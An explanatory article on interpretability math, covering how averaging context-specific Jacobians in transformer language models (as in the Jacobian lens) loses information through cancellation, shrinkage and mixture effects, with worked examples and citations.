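# What is lost when local Jacobians are averaged over contexts: cancellation, shrinkage and mixture effects

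## Local Jacobians and the averaged map

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the model between the text and the prediction. One of its basic tools is the derivative, which measures how strongly a small change in one internal quantity affects a later one. Its value depends on the text the model is reading, so to describe the model in general, researchers often compute derivatives on many texts and take the mean. The best-known tool of this kind is the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The mean can fail to resemble any of the individual derivatives, and this happens in three ways: cancellation, shrinkage and mixture.

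### The residual stream and the unembedding

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. Each layer in turn computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. Attention components carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while feed-forward components work on one position at a time. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) writes $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $L$ for the final layer. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

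After the final layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score for its token, and a high score means the model is likely to produce that token next.

Vectors from earlier layers have no such translation into words. The logit lens, an older technique, applies $W_U$ to them as if every layer used the final layer's coordinates. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, because the model has not yet rotated its representations into output coordinates.

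### The Jacobian as a table of small-change responses

The derivative of a function of one number is its slope. The function $f(h) = h^2$ has slope 6 at $h = 3$. If $h$ rises by 0.01, the slope predicts that $f$ will rise by 0.06, close to the true rise of 0.0601. If $h$ rises by 1 instead, the slope predicts a rise of 6, but the true rise is 7.

The map from one layer of a transformer to a later one takes in $d$ numbers and gives out $d$ numbers, so it has $d \times d$ slopes. The Jacobian is the table that holds them. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which output number $i$ moves per unit of small change in input number $j$. For Pythia-2.8B that makes about 6.6 million entries. Multiplying the table by a small change $\delta$ gives the predicted change in the output:

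$$f(h + \delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta$$

The prediction becomes exact only as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. Yan and colleagues point out that its useful range is shorter where the function bends sharply. The table is specific to the point at which it was computed.

The point at which a local Jacobian is evaluated includes more than $h$, the activation under study. For example, if $f(h, c) = c \times h$, where $c$ is a number that the model computes from the rest of the prompt, the derivative with respect to $h$ is $c$. Increasing $h$ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 in a prompt where $c = 2$, and by $-0.1$ in a prompt where $c = -1$. The multiplication rule, which plays the part of the model's weights here, is the same in both prompts, so it isn't enough to determine the derivative.

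Transformers contain many products like this. An attention weight, which depends on the text, multiplies information from an earlier position. A neuron's activation function may have a slope near zero for one input and near one for another. Any such context-dependent factor is a gate, and a route through the network from an input direction to an output direction usually passes through many gates. A single sentence can change many of them at once. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process every feature according to the new rule.

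### From one context to the mean of many

A context, in what follows, is one prompt together with the token positions at which a derivative is taken: a source position $t$, where the activation changes, and a target position $t'$, where the effect appears. The difference $t' - t$ is the lag. The local Jacobian of context $c$ is

$$J_c = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad \text{in context } c$$

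and the averaged Jacobian, $\bar{J}$ or "J-bar", is the entry-by-entry mean over $N$ contexts:

$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} J_c$$

In the $c \times h$ example, if $c$ is 2 on one prompt and $-1$ on another, the mean Jacobian is 0.5, which has the wrong size for both prompts and the wrong sign for the second.

For any input change $v$, the response $\bar{J}v$ exactly equals the mean of the individual responses $J_c v$, because matrix multiplication distributes over sums. Most other properties of a matrix do not survive averaging. Ostrow and colleagues write, "An average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." For example, rotating the plane by 60 degrees to the left or to the right preserves the length of every vector, but the mean of the two rotation matrices halves every length.

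Researchers averaged Jacobians before the Jacobian lens was introduced. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. For each relation, they computed the Jacobian from the model's internal representation of the subject to the representation from which it predicts the answer, and averaged it over eight examples. Because all eight examples expressed the same relation, their contexts had much more in common than those used for the Jacobian lens.

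### The Jacobian lens

The lens has one matrix per layer. In the form in which Yan and colleagues give it, the matrix and the readout are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes a mean over source positions, target positions at or after the source, and prompts, of which the original recipe uses 1,000. The mean includes later positions because a model may store a concept at one token and use it several words later, and it omits earlier ones because information in these models flows only forwards through the text. The text stays fixed, so the derivative measures how a change affects the model's processing of the existing words, but not which words the model would go on to write.

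The compact formula does not show how positions are weighted. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, reproduced the reference procedure with 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, leaving out the first 16 positions and the last one. The procedure sums the effects on all target positions, then takes the mean over source positions and prompts. In a full-length passage, the earliest source position therefore contributes 111 terms and the latest contributes one. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on steering AI agents that uses ready-made lenses, gives the same estimator and warns against replacing the sum with a uniform mean over pairs of positions. Within a single prompt, the replacement only rescales the matrix, but across prompts of different lengths it changes how much each source position counts. Two matrices called "the mean Jacobian" can therefore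 be means over differently weighted contexts.

Reading an activation with the lens takes four steps:

1. Multiply the activation $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$. The result is a vector in the final layer's coordinates, and it stands in for the work of all the layers in between.
2. Apply the model's own final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. An error in the overall scale of $J_\ell$ disappears at this point.
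3. Multiply by $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. Apply the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and list the tokens from the top.

With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, the same four steps give the logit lens.

A Jacobian describes responses to small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation, which is not small. The lens also leaves out any constant term. Hernandez and colleagues included one in their approximation, which multiplies the subject's representation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. The approximation did markedly worse when they replaced the matrix with the identity and kept the fixed vector. The ranked list from a Jacobian lens is therefore not a prediction of the final layer's activation, even in a context whose local Jacobian equals the mean.

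The lens averages the Jacobians between residual streams and then applies one normalisation. The result is not the mean effect on token scores, because the derivative of the model's final normalisation changes with the context. *REVEAL* explicitly distinguishes these two quantities.

### Why average at all

The derivative from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word when a certain direction is active with how that particular prompt uses the direction. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to isolate the general disposition. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models that builds on the same construction, gives this reason for averaging over generic contexts. Yan and colleagues likewise describe the lens's top tokens as what an activation is disposed to say across contexts, rather than what it happens to say in one.

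A prompt from Wang and Reid illustrates the mixture. It asks what lies across the northern border of the US state that is home to the Space Needle. To answer "Canada", the model has to pass through an intermediate concept, which they take to be Seattle. Strengthening the Seattle direction slightly at a middle layer should push the output towards "Canada" in this prompt, because the question is about a border. It may also push the output towards the word "Seattle". The push towards "Canada" should be small in the mean over 1,000 unrelated passages, because very few of them ask about borders. If the push towards "Seattle" recurs in most of them, it remains in the mean, and the lens shows "Seattle".

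Ostrow and colleagues formalize this reasoning by writing each local Jacobian as a shared part plus a context-specific part, $J_c = S + R_c$, so that the mean $\bar{J}$ is $S$ plus the mean of the $R_c$. The mean isolates $S$ to the extent that the context-specific parts send the same input in unrelated directions and so cancel when averaged. Whether they cancel depends on the model and the choice of prompts, and it can fail to happen. The split also doesn't prove that a substantial shared part exists, because we can write the matrices in any collection as $J_c = \bar{J} + (J_c - \bar{J})$. The second term averages to zero by construction, even if no $J_c$ in the collection is close to $\bar{J}$.

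### Four uses of one matrix

Whether the lost context-specific part matters depends on what the matrix is for.

The safest use of $\bar{J}$ is to describe a typical effect, where "typical" means the arithmetic mean over a stated set of contexts, because $\bar{J}$ is then correct by definition. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses averaged Jacobians this way to label a model's weights. It takes the direction that one column of a weight matrix writes into the network, passes it through the averaged map and lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The paper states that the result is not the column's contribution on any individual prompt.

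Using $\bar{J}$ to predict the effect of a change in one particular prompt requires a much stronger assumption, that $J_c$ is close to $\bar{J}$ in that prompt. Cui and colleagues also made small changes along weight directions in 720 cases from nine models and found that predicted and actual changes in token scores had the same sign 98.0% of the time. But they set out to test the equation for a single prompt, which uses that prompt's own Jacobian. Their result supports local derivatives as predictors of local effects, but it doesn't show how well the average would have predicted them.

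Reading out concepts requires less precision. Researchers judge a readout by whether a concept that the model must have used appears near the top of a ranked list of tokens. Wang and Reid score it on six families of tasks with known intermediate concepts, including multi-step factual questions, arithmetic and rhyme. A map can do well on such a test even if it gets the size of every effect wrong, as long as it ranks the right token above the others.

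The same matrix also gives directions for interventions. For a token with unembedding row $w$, a small change along $\bar{J}^{\top} w$ raises that token's score the most on average, ignoring the final normalisation. Researchers add this direction to an activation, remove it, or swap it for another token's direction, and observe the effect on the model. The direction then has to work in a particular prompt and for a change that is not infinitesimal. Wang and Reid treat reading and intervening as separate empirical questions, and their results support this. They worked mainly with Mamba models, which use a running memory of the text instead of attention. In a typical two-step task, the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico as the unstated intermediate, and the model should then answer "Spanish". The editing method that worked best for making a model name a chosen concept often made the models output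 the edited concept itself, which is equivalent to answering "Mexico".

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues tested separately whether the averaged map predicted the model's answers for new subjects and whether its inverse could be used to edit a subject's representation so that the answer changed. The map's predictions matched the model's answers more than 60% of the time for almost half of their 47 relations. The map also underestimated the size of changes in the model's output, so they had to multiply it by a constant greater than one.

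Averaging local Jacobians over contexts loses information in three ways. Cancellation occurs when the Jacobians in different contexts map the same input change to opposing or unrelated output directions, so the mean effect is weak or zero even though the effect in each context is strong. Shrinkage occurs when a path has high gain in some contexts and little in the rest, so its mean gain is well below its gain in the contexts where it is active. A mixture effect occurs when the contexts fall into distinct regimes, each with its own characteristic map, and the mean of those maps has properties that no single regime has.

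## What the mean estimates and how much it leaves out

To first order, the averaged Jacobian exactly predicts the mean response to a small fixed change. The more widely individual responses vary around that mean, the less reliably it predicts the response in a single context.

### The best single matrix

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, checked predictions of this kind in four language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions ("features") out of thousands, and moved activations a short way along single features. The output they measured was one number, the log-probability of the right answer, so the Jacobian reduces to a gradient. The median ratio of the measured mean effect to the mean gradient was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. When the steps grew to five times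 a feature's largest observed activation, the error was more than half the size of the prediction for most features. Guo and colleagues averaged effects and gradients over the same prompts, so the close match supports the small-change approximation but doesn't show that the mean gradient predicts the effect on a single prompt.

The change also has to be the same in every context. Researchers often switch a feature off, which changes it only where it is active. For example, suppose a path has gain 3 in a tenth of contexts and 0 in the rest, and a feature has activation 1 in that same tenth and 0 elsewhere. Switching the feature off changes the output by $-3$ in a tenth of contexts, or $-0.3$ on average. Multiplying the mean gain (0.3) by the mean change ($-0.1$) gives $-0.03$, which is ten times too small. The difference is the covariance between gain and change. Guo and colleagues found that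 this covariance was larger than the product of the means for a substantial share of their features.

$\bar{J}$ has a second claim to be the right summary. For any constant matrix $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|J_c - A\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\|J_c - \bar{J}\|_F^2 + \|\bar{J} - A\|_F^2$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Only the last term depends on $A$, and it is zero when $A = \bar{J}$. So no other constant matrix has a smaller mean squared distance to the local Jacobians. The best constant matrix can still be far from all of them, however, because nothing limits the size of the first term on the right.

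### The retained share

To measure how far, fix an input direction $v$ and write the response in context $c$ as the mean response plus a deviation:

$$J_c v = \bar{J}v + (J_c - \bar{J})v$$

The squared length of the left side equals the squared lengths of the two parts plus twice their dot product. The dot product drops out of the mean over contexts, because $\bar{J}v$ is the same everywhere and the deviations average to zero. This leaves

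$$\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|^2 = \|\bar{J}v\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|(J_c - \bar{J})v\|^2$$

It is the familiar rule that a mean of squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, applied to vectors. The retained share is the part of the total that the mean response accounts for:

$$R(v) = \frac{\|\bar{J}v\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|^2}$$

$R(v)$ is 1 if every context gives the same response and 0 if the mean response is zero. Predicting no response in every context gives a mean squared error of $\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|^2$, and predicting $\bar{J}v$ instead reduces that error by the fraction $R(v)$.

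Ostrow and colleagues use a related identity for the context-specific part of the Jacobian. For the whole Jacobian it reads

$$\|\bar{J}v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\langle J_c v,\, J_{c'} v\rangle$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are two contexts drawn independently. The numerator of the retained share is thus the average overlap between the responses of two random contexts. If the response in one context gives no hint of the response in another, the share is near zero.

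In practice the mean comes from a finite sample. With $N$ independent contexts, the squared length of the sample mean is too large on average by $1/N$ of the scatter. A true retained share of 0.066 would be estimated at about 0.16 with 10 contexts and 0.067 with 1,000. Adding contexts shrinks this error but does not reduce the scatter. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 and found that the Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens with as few as 10. This result shows how quickly the estimate becomes useful for reading concepts, but not how closely any one context resembles the mean, since an accurately estimated mean can have a low retained share.

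Summing the variance identity over a full set of perpendicular input directions gives the same identity for whole matrices, with Frobenius norms in place of lengths. Mackey and colleagues computed the corresponding share, which they call "coherence", in three models. They report only a ratio, the share for Jacobians restricted to directions in which the activations vary divided by the share for full Jacobians. This ratio fell from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.13 at layer 24 in Llama-3.2 3B, and from 0.88 at layer 12 to 0.13 at layer 24 in Qwen-2.5 7B. In OLMo-2 7B it never fell below 0.44.

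Mackey and colleagues attribute the fall in the ratio to cancellation, but the ratio alone can't establish that, because it also falls when contexts respond in the same direction with unequal strength. Activations also vary along different directions in different contexts, so restricting each Jacobian to its own context's directions makes the restricted Jacobians differ even if the full Jacobians are identical.

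### Coherence and evenness of gain

Separating direction from strength takes one extra quantity, the mean size of the individual responses, $\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|$. Multiplying and dividing by its square gives

$$R(v) = \left(\frac{\|\bar{J}v\|}{\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|}\right)^2 \times \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|^2}$$

The ratio inside the first bracket is the context coherence. It is 1 when all the responses point the same way, whatever their sizes, and cancellation lowers it when they point in opposing or unrelated directions.

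The second factor, the evenness of gain, depends only on the sizes of the responses, not their directions. It equals $1/(1 + s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. It is 1 when every response has the same size and one half when the standard deviation equals the mean. It is much lower for a path whose response is strong in a few contexts and close to zero in the rest, so it measures shrinkage.

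An example with three paths shows both losses. Each path has its own input and output directions, and their gains vary independently. The first path has gain 0.5 in every context. The second has gain $+2$ or $-2$, equally often. The third has gain 3 in a tenth of contexts and 0 otherwise. The root-mean-square gain (the square root of the mean squared gain) measures how strongly a path typically acts, regardless of sign.

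| Gain across contexts | Mean gain | Root-mean-square gain | Context coherence | Evenness | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $+2$ or $-2$, equally often | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 in a tenth, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The constant path has the largest mean gain and the sign-changing path the smallest, but ranking the paths by root-mean-square gain reverses the order. The lens's final normalisation cannot correct this, because it rescales the whole output and preserves the proportions between paths. If each path led to its own token and an activation contained equal amounts of all three inputs, the lens would rank the constant path's token first, even though that path is the weakest by root-mean-square gain.

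The squared gains, averaged over contexts, add up to $0.25 + 4 + 0.9 = 5.15$. The squares of the mean gains add up to $0.25 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.34$, so the mean keeps about 6.6% of the total. The best constant matrix therefore has a mean squared error only about 6.6% lower than a matrix of zeros. In the nine contexts out of ten where the rare path is closed, the local Jacobian is 2.02 away from $\bar{J}$ and 2.06 away from the zero matrix.

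The two factors are defined for an input direction, and their values can change when that direction feeds several paths. For an input with equal parts of all three, the retained share is still 6.6%, but the context coherence is 0.26 and the evenness is 0.96. The evenness now barely reflects the rare path's unevenness. When that path opens, it turns the combined response towards its own output direction, which counts as disagreement between contexts. Low coherence therefore doesn't prove that any path changes sign.

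Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobians from single samples were sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few were far larger than the rest. They therefore also tried an entry-by-entry median, and the lens performed about as well with it as with the mean. In the three-path example, though, the rare path's median gain is 0, so a median would remove that path entirely.

A high retained share does not guarantee that the mean has the right structure either. Suppose half the contexts have gains 4 and 1 along two directions, and the other half have gains 1 and 4. In every context, one direction has four times the gain of the other, but the mean has gain 2.5 along both. The retained share for the whole matrix is still 0.74. Ostrow and colleagues prove a more general version for matrices that have the same steeply decreasing list of gains, assigned in random order to a shared set of directions.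 As the number of matrices grows, all the gains of their mean converge to a single value.

### Averaging over lags

The lens averages over lags as well as over contexts, and responses at different lags can also oppose one another. In October 2026 Ostrow and colleagues published a factorisation that separates the two. Write $K(c,\tau)$ for the Jacobian in context $c$ at lag $\tau$, and $G_c$ for its mean over lags 1 to $H$. (The original lens also includes lag 0, the effect on the same position.) In this notation a context is a prompt and a source position, without a particular target. For a unit input direction $v$, they define three quantities:

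$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{a}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}$$

The magnitude $a$ is the mean size of the response. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is high when the response keeps its direction from one target position to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is high when the lag-averaged responses point in the same direction across contexts. The denominators cancel in the product, so $a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$ is exactly the length of the averaged response. The direction that the lens amplifies most has the largest product, but not necessarily the largest magnitude.

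Suppose there are two contexts, two lags and a single output number. In context A the responses are 3 at the first lag and 1 at the second. In context B they are 1 and $-3$. The mean size of the four responses is 2. Averaging over lags gives 2 for A and $-1$ for B. The mean size of these two averages is 1.5, so the lag coherence is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. The overall mean is 0.5, so the context coherence is $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. Multiplying the mean size of the responses by the two coherences gives the overall mean, $2 \times 0.75 \times 1/3 = 0.5$.

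If we average over contexts before lags, the two coherences swap values, becoming 0.75 for contexts and one third for lags. Their product stays the same, but more of the loss is now attributed to averaging over lags. Ostrow and colleagues note this dependence on order and average over lags first. Anyone publishing a context coherence therefore needs to state the averaging order, because two research groups could otherwise report different values for the same data.

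The factorisation also treats rare strong paths differently from the retained share. A path with gain 3 in a tenth of contexts has magnitude 0.3 and full coherence, exactly like a path with gain 0.3 everywhere. The magnitude is a mean, so shrinkage is already inside it. Recovering the retained share requires the evenness of gain as an extra factor:

$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K(c,\tau)v\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)v\|^2} = \rho_c^2\,\rho_\tau^2 \times \frac{a^2}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)v\|^2}$$

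For the four numbers above, the evenness is $4/5$ and the retained share is 0.05. Ostrow and colleagues measured $a$, $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ in four open models and found that the lens's leading directions were more coherent than random ones. Those measurements do not show how unevenly the gain was distributed across contexts.

None of these quantities measures how much of the activation a direction accounts for. Gurnee and colleagues report that sparse combinations of lens directions never explain more than 10% of activation variance. This figure is unrelated to the retained share. Ostrow and colleagues construct an example in which the lens stays fixed while the share of activation variance along its only direction can take any value between 0 and 1.

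### The mean Jacobian as a regression slope

All of this concerns small changes, whereas the lens multiplies $\bar{J}$ by the entire activation. In August 2026 Yan and colleagues offered a justification for doing so. They treat the later activation as a function $y = f(h)$ of the earlier one and ask which straight-line formula $Wh + b$ predicts $y$ best over the activations the model produces. The least-squares answer has slope

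$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If $\bar{J}$ were equal to $W^*$, the lens would use the best linear predictor of the later activation, apart from the constant $b$.

The two are equal when $h$ follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. This is Stein's lemma, and in one dimension the proof takes a line. The standard normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(h) = -h\,p(h)$. Integrating by parts, and assuming that $f$ grows slowly enough for the boundary terms to vanish,

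$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'p\,dh = -\int f p'\,dh = \int h f p\,dh = \mathbb{E}[h f(h)]$$

The left end is the mean derivative, and the right end is the covariance of $h$ and $f(h)$, which is also the regression slope because $h$ has variance 1. For other smooth densities $p$, the same steps give a mean derivative of $-\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)]$, where $s$ is the derivative of $\log p$. The function $s$ is a straight line only when $p$ is Gaussian, which makes the expression a regression slope for every $f$.

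The function $f(h) = h^3$ has derivative $3h^2$. If $h$ is standard normal, the mean derivative and the regression slope $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$ are both 3, as the lemma requires. If $h$ is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its mean and variance are unchanged and the mean derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1 because the line $y = h$ passes through both observed points. A similar gap remains if $h$ has a continuous distribution with two narrow bell-shaped peaks around $+1$ and $-1$. When each peak has standard deviation 0.1, the mean derivative is 3.03 and the slope is 1.05.

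At $h = 1$, increasing $h$ by 0.1 raises $h^3$ by 0.331, close to the 0.3 that the derivative predicts. A slope of 1 predicts an increase of only 0.1, though it gives the exact value of $f$ at both observed points.

Yan and colleagues distinguish two errors, and the same function can produce either one alone. The nonlinear error is what remains after the best straight-line fit, and the non-Gaussian error is the gap between $W^*$ and $\bar{J}$. With normal $h$, the nonlinear error is 6 out of a total variance of 15, or 40%, and the gap is zero. With $h = \pm 1$, the nonlinear error is zero and the gap is $-2$.

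They estimate the overall squared error by adding the nonlinear error to the squared Frobenius norm of the gap. That sum is exact only when the activation's components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The general formula for the squared prediction error replaces the second term with

$$\mathbb{E}\|(W^* - \bar{J})(h - \mathbb{E}[h])\|^2$$

which gives more weight to errors along directions where the activation varies a lot. In a residual stream, some directions vary far more than others, so the choice of formula can matter.

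In a layer-by-layer analysis of Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the source layer approached the target. Yan and colleagues take this as an explanation for the lens's poor readouts in early layers. The explanation is plausible, but the trend isn't strong evidence for it, because nearly any linear approximation improves as the source nears the target. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so with few layers left, the map between source and target is close to the identity.

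### Why the equality fails in a transformer

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Some components have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For the cubic function and any $h$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean derivative is 3 and the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, which heavy tails increase. The two-sided exponential distribution, whose tails are mildly heavy, gives a slope of 6. But if $f$ is a straight line, the two are equal for every distribution. So when activations are not Gaussian, the mean derivative and regression slope are not guaranteed to be equal, and the size of the gap has to be measured.

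Guo and colleagues measured such a gap, though not for the lens. They regressed the log-probability of the answer on the strength of a single feature and compared the slope with the mean gradient along that feature. The median gradient was 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope across their four models. These figures come from groups of three to eleven prompts and from features selected for their association with the output. The lens averages over far more varied text, so its gap may be quite different. Still, the comparison shows that a mean derivative and a regression slope can differ by a factor of more than 20 in a real model.

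The tuned lens is a readout trained to match the model's own next-token predictions, with a matrix and a constant term for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicted the output best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. This is indirect evidence that the Jacobian lens is not close to the optimal linear predictor. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the Jacobian lens has no constant term and averages over later positions as well as the present one. In the early layers, the constant accounted for almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens.

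Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's lemma to motivate a "template lens" for words that span several tokens. For each word, they take the model's mean activation just before the word would appear, subtract the average over other words, and correct for the overall covariance of the activations. If the activations were Gaussian, the result would approximate a Jacobian lens direction. The two lenses performed about equally well on single-token concepts, but the template lens sometimes showed the eventual answer in early layers, where the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate steps. The template lens is a form of regression, so it can pick up signals that help predict the output but don't cause it.

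A regression slope depends only on the activations and outputs that occur, but the mean Jacobian also depends on how the function behaves near those activations. For example, $h$ and $h^3$ agree at $+1$ and $-1$ but have derivatives 1 and 3 there. Mackey and colleagues prove that if the activations lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, then under mild conditions one can change the mean Jacobian without changing any observed output, by altering the function away from the surface. They also came close to doing this in Llama-3.2 3B. For a sentence ending in "fruit flies like a banana", a small trained addition to the model moved "banana" down to rank 83 in the lens readout and put "toaster" first, without changing the model's most likely continuation.

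Even if activations were Gaussian, the mean derivative could differ from the regression slope, because the later activation depends on the rest of the context as well as on $h$. The derivative holds that context fixed, while the regression lets it vary with $h$. As a linear example, let the output be $h + 2c$, where $c$ is an activation at another position, and $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1 in every context, but the regression slope on $h$ is $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$, because a high $h$ tends to come with a high $c$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it accounts for a large part of the gap that Guo and colleagues measured. Such correlations are normal in a language model, because activations at different positions come from the same text.

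Regressing on $h$ and $c$ together recovers the coefficient 1. For a transformer, that would mean including the activations at every position that affects the output, and their joint distribution would have to be Gaussian for Stein's lemma to apply.

The retained share can be small even when the equality holds. In the earlier $c \times h$ example, where $c$ is 2 or $-1$ equally often, let $h$ be standard normal and independent of $c$. The regression slope then equals the mean Jacobian, 0.5, but the mean squared gain is 2.5, so the retained share is $0.25/2.5 = 0.1$.

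## Cancellation between contexts with opposite effects

In the earlier three-path example, one path had a gain of $+2$ in half the contexts and $-2$ in the other half, so its gain averaged to zero. A model's weights are the same in every context, so a change of sign like this must come from something the model computes from the rest of the text.

### How one change comes to have opposite effects

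Negation is the obvious candidate for a context that reverses an effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the phrase it negates, and attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of the examples, the output of middle-layer attention promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, it suppressed words for the ruled-out concept.

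These two mechanisms would affect a Jacobian differently. Suppose a small change strengthens the concept "gas" at its own token. In an affirmative prompt, the change pushes the output towards "gas". After "not", suppression would exactly reverse that push, while construction would redirect it towards "solid". Zhou and colleagues compared activations and outputs rather than derivatives, so their percentages don't measure how often Jacobians reverse.

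Negation also often fails to reverse an effect. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested eight recent models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the originally correct answers stayed the same under negation. When Gemma 3-12B did change its answer, several attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) gave less weight to words such as "Spain", which weakened the path from "Spain" to "Madrid" without reversing it. A separate set of neurons promoted an alternative such as "Paris".

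Inserting "not" moved the activation at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the individual changes and their mean averaged 0.85, where 1 means identical directions. Later layers turn this shared change into an effect that depends on the question, lowering the score for "Madrid" when the question is about Spain and for, say, "Tokyo" when it is about Japan. Averaged over many questions, the effect on any one city's name would be small.

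Attention can reverse an effect without any negation. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position. The softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. A change in the query moves weight from some positions to others. *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall, gives the exact derivative of the output $y$ with respect to the query $q$ when the keys and values stay fixed:

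$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, V^{\top} S K$$

The rows of $K$ and $V$ are the context's own keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $S$ contains the derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives these as $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ for a position's own score and $-\alpha_i\alpha_j$ for another position's. With only two positions, the response to a small query change $\delta q$ is

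$$\delta y = \frac{\alpha_1 \alpha_2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(v_1 - v_2)\,\big[(k_1 - k_2)\cdot \delta q\big]$$

Swapping the two values reverses the response. Suppose a head's keys mark which of two people the text named first, and its values carry the people's names. If the two attention weights start out equal and a query change raises the first-named person's score by 0.1 relative to the other's, the output moves by $0.025\,(v_{\text{Anna}} - v_{\text{Ben}})$ in "Anna thanked Ben" and by the negative of that in "Ben thanked Anna". If both orders are equally common, the mean response is zero.

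By contrast, a head multiplies a change to a value vector by a weight that is never negative, so the context can weaken the change's effect but not reverse it, as long as the change does not alter the weights. The total effect can still reverse if two heads pass the change on with opposite signs and the context determines which is active. It can also reverse in the gated feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen models. Each neuron there multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream, so the derivative with respect to one contains the other, which can be negative.

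### Exact opposition and unrelated directions

Suppose every response has the same length and lies along one line, pointing one way in a fraction $p$ of contexts and the other way in the rest. The context coherence is then $|2p - 1|$ and the retained share is $(2p-1)^2$. Both are zero when the two directions are equally common. If a tenth of contexts contain a negation that fully reverses the effect, the coherence is 0.8 and the retained share is 0.64. The mean is then roughly right in affirmative contexts but has the wrong sign in negated ones, so a fairly high retained share does not rule out a complete reversal in a minority of contexts.

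Averaging can also remove most of the response when no two responses are opposed. Suppose contexts fall into 100 equally common groups, and the same input change moves the output in a different direction in each group, with all the directions perpendicular to one another. The mean response is then a tenth as long as the individual ones, and the retained share is 0.01.

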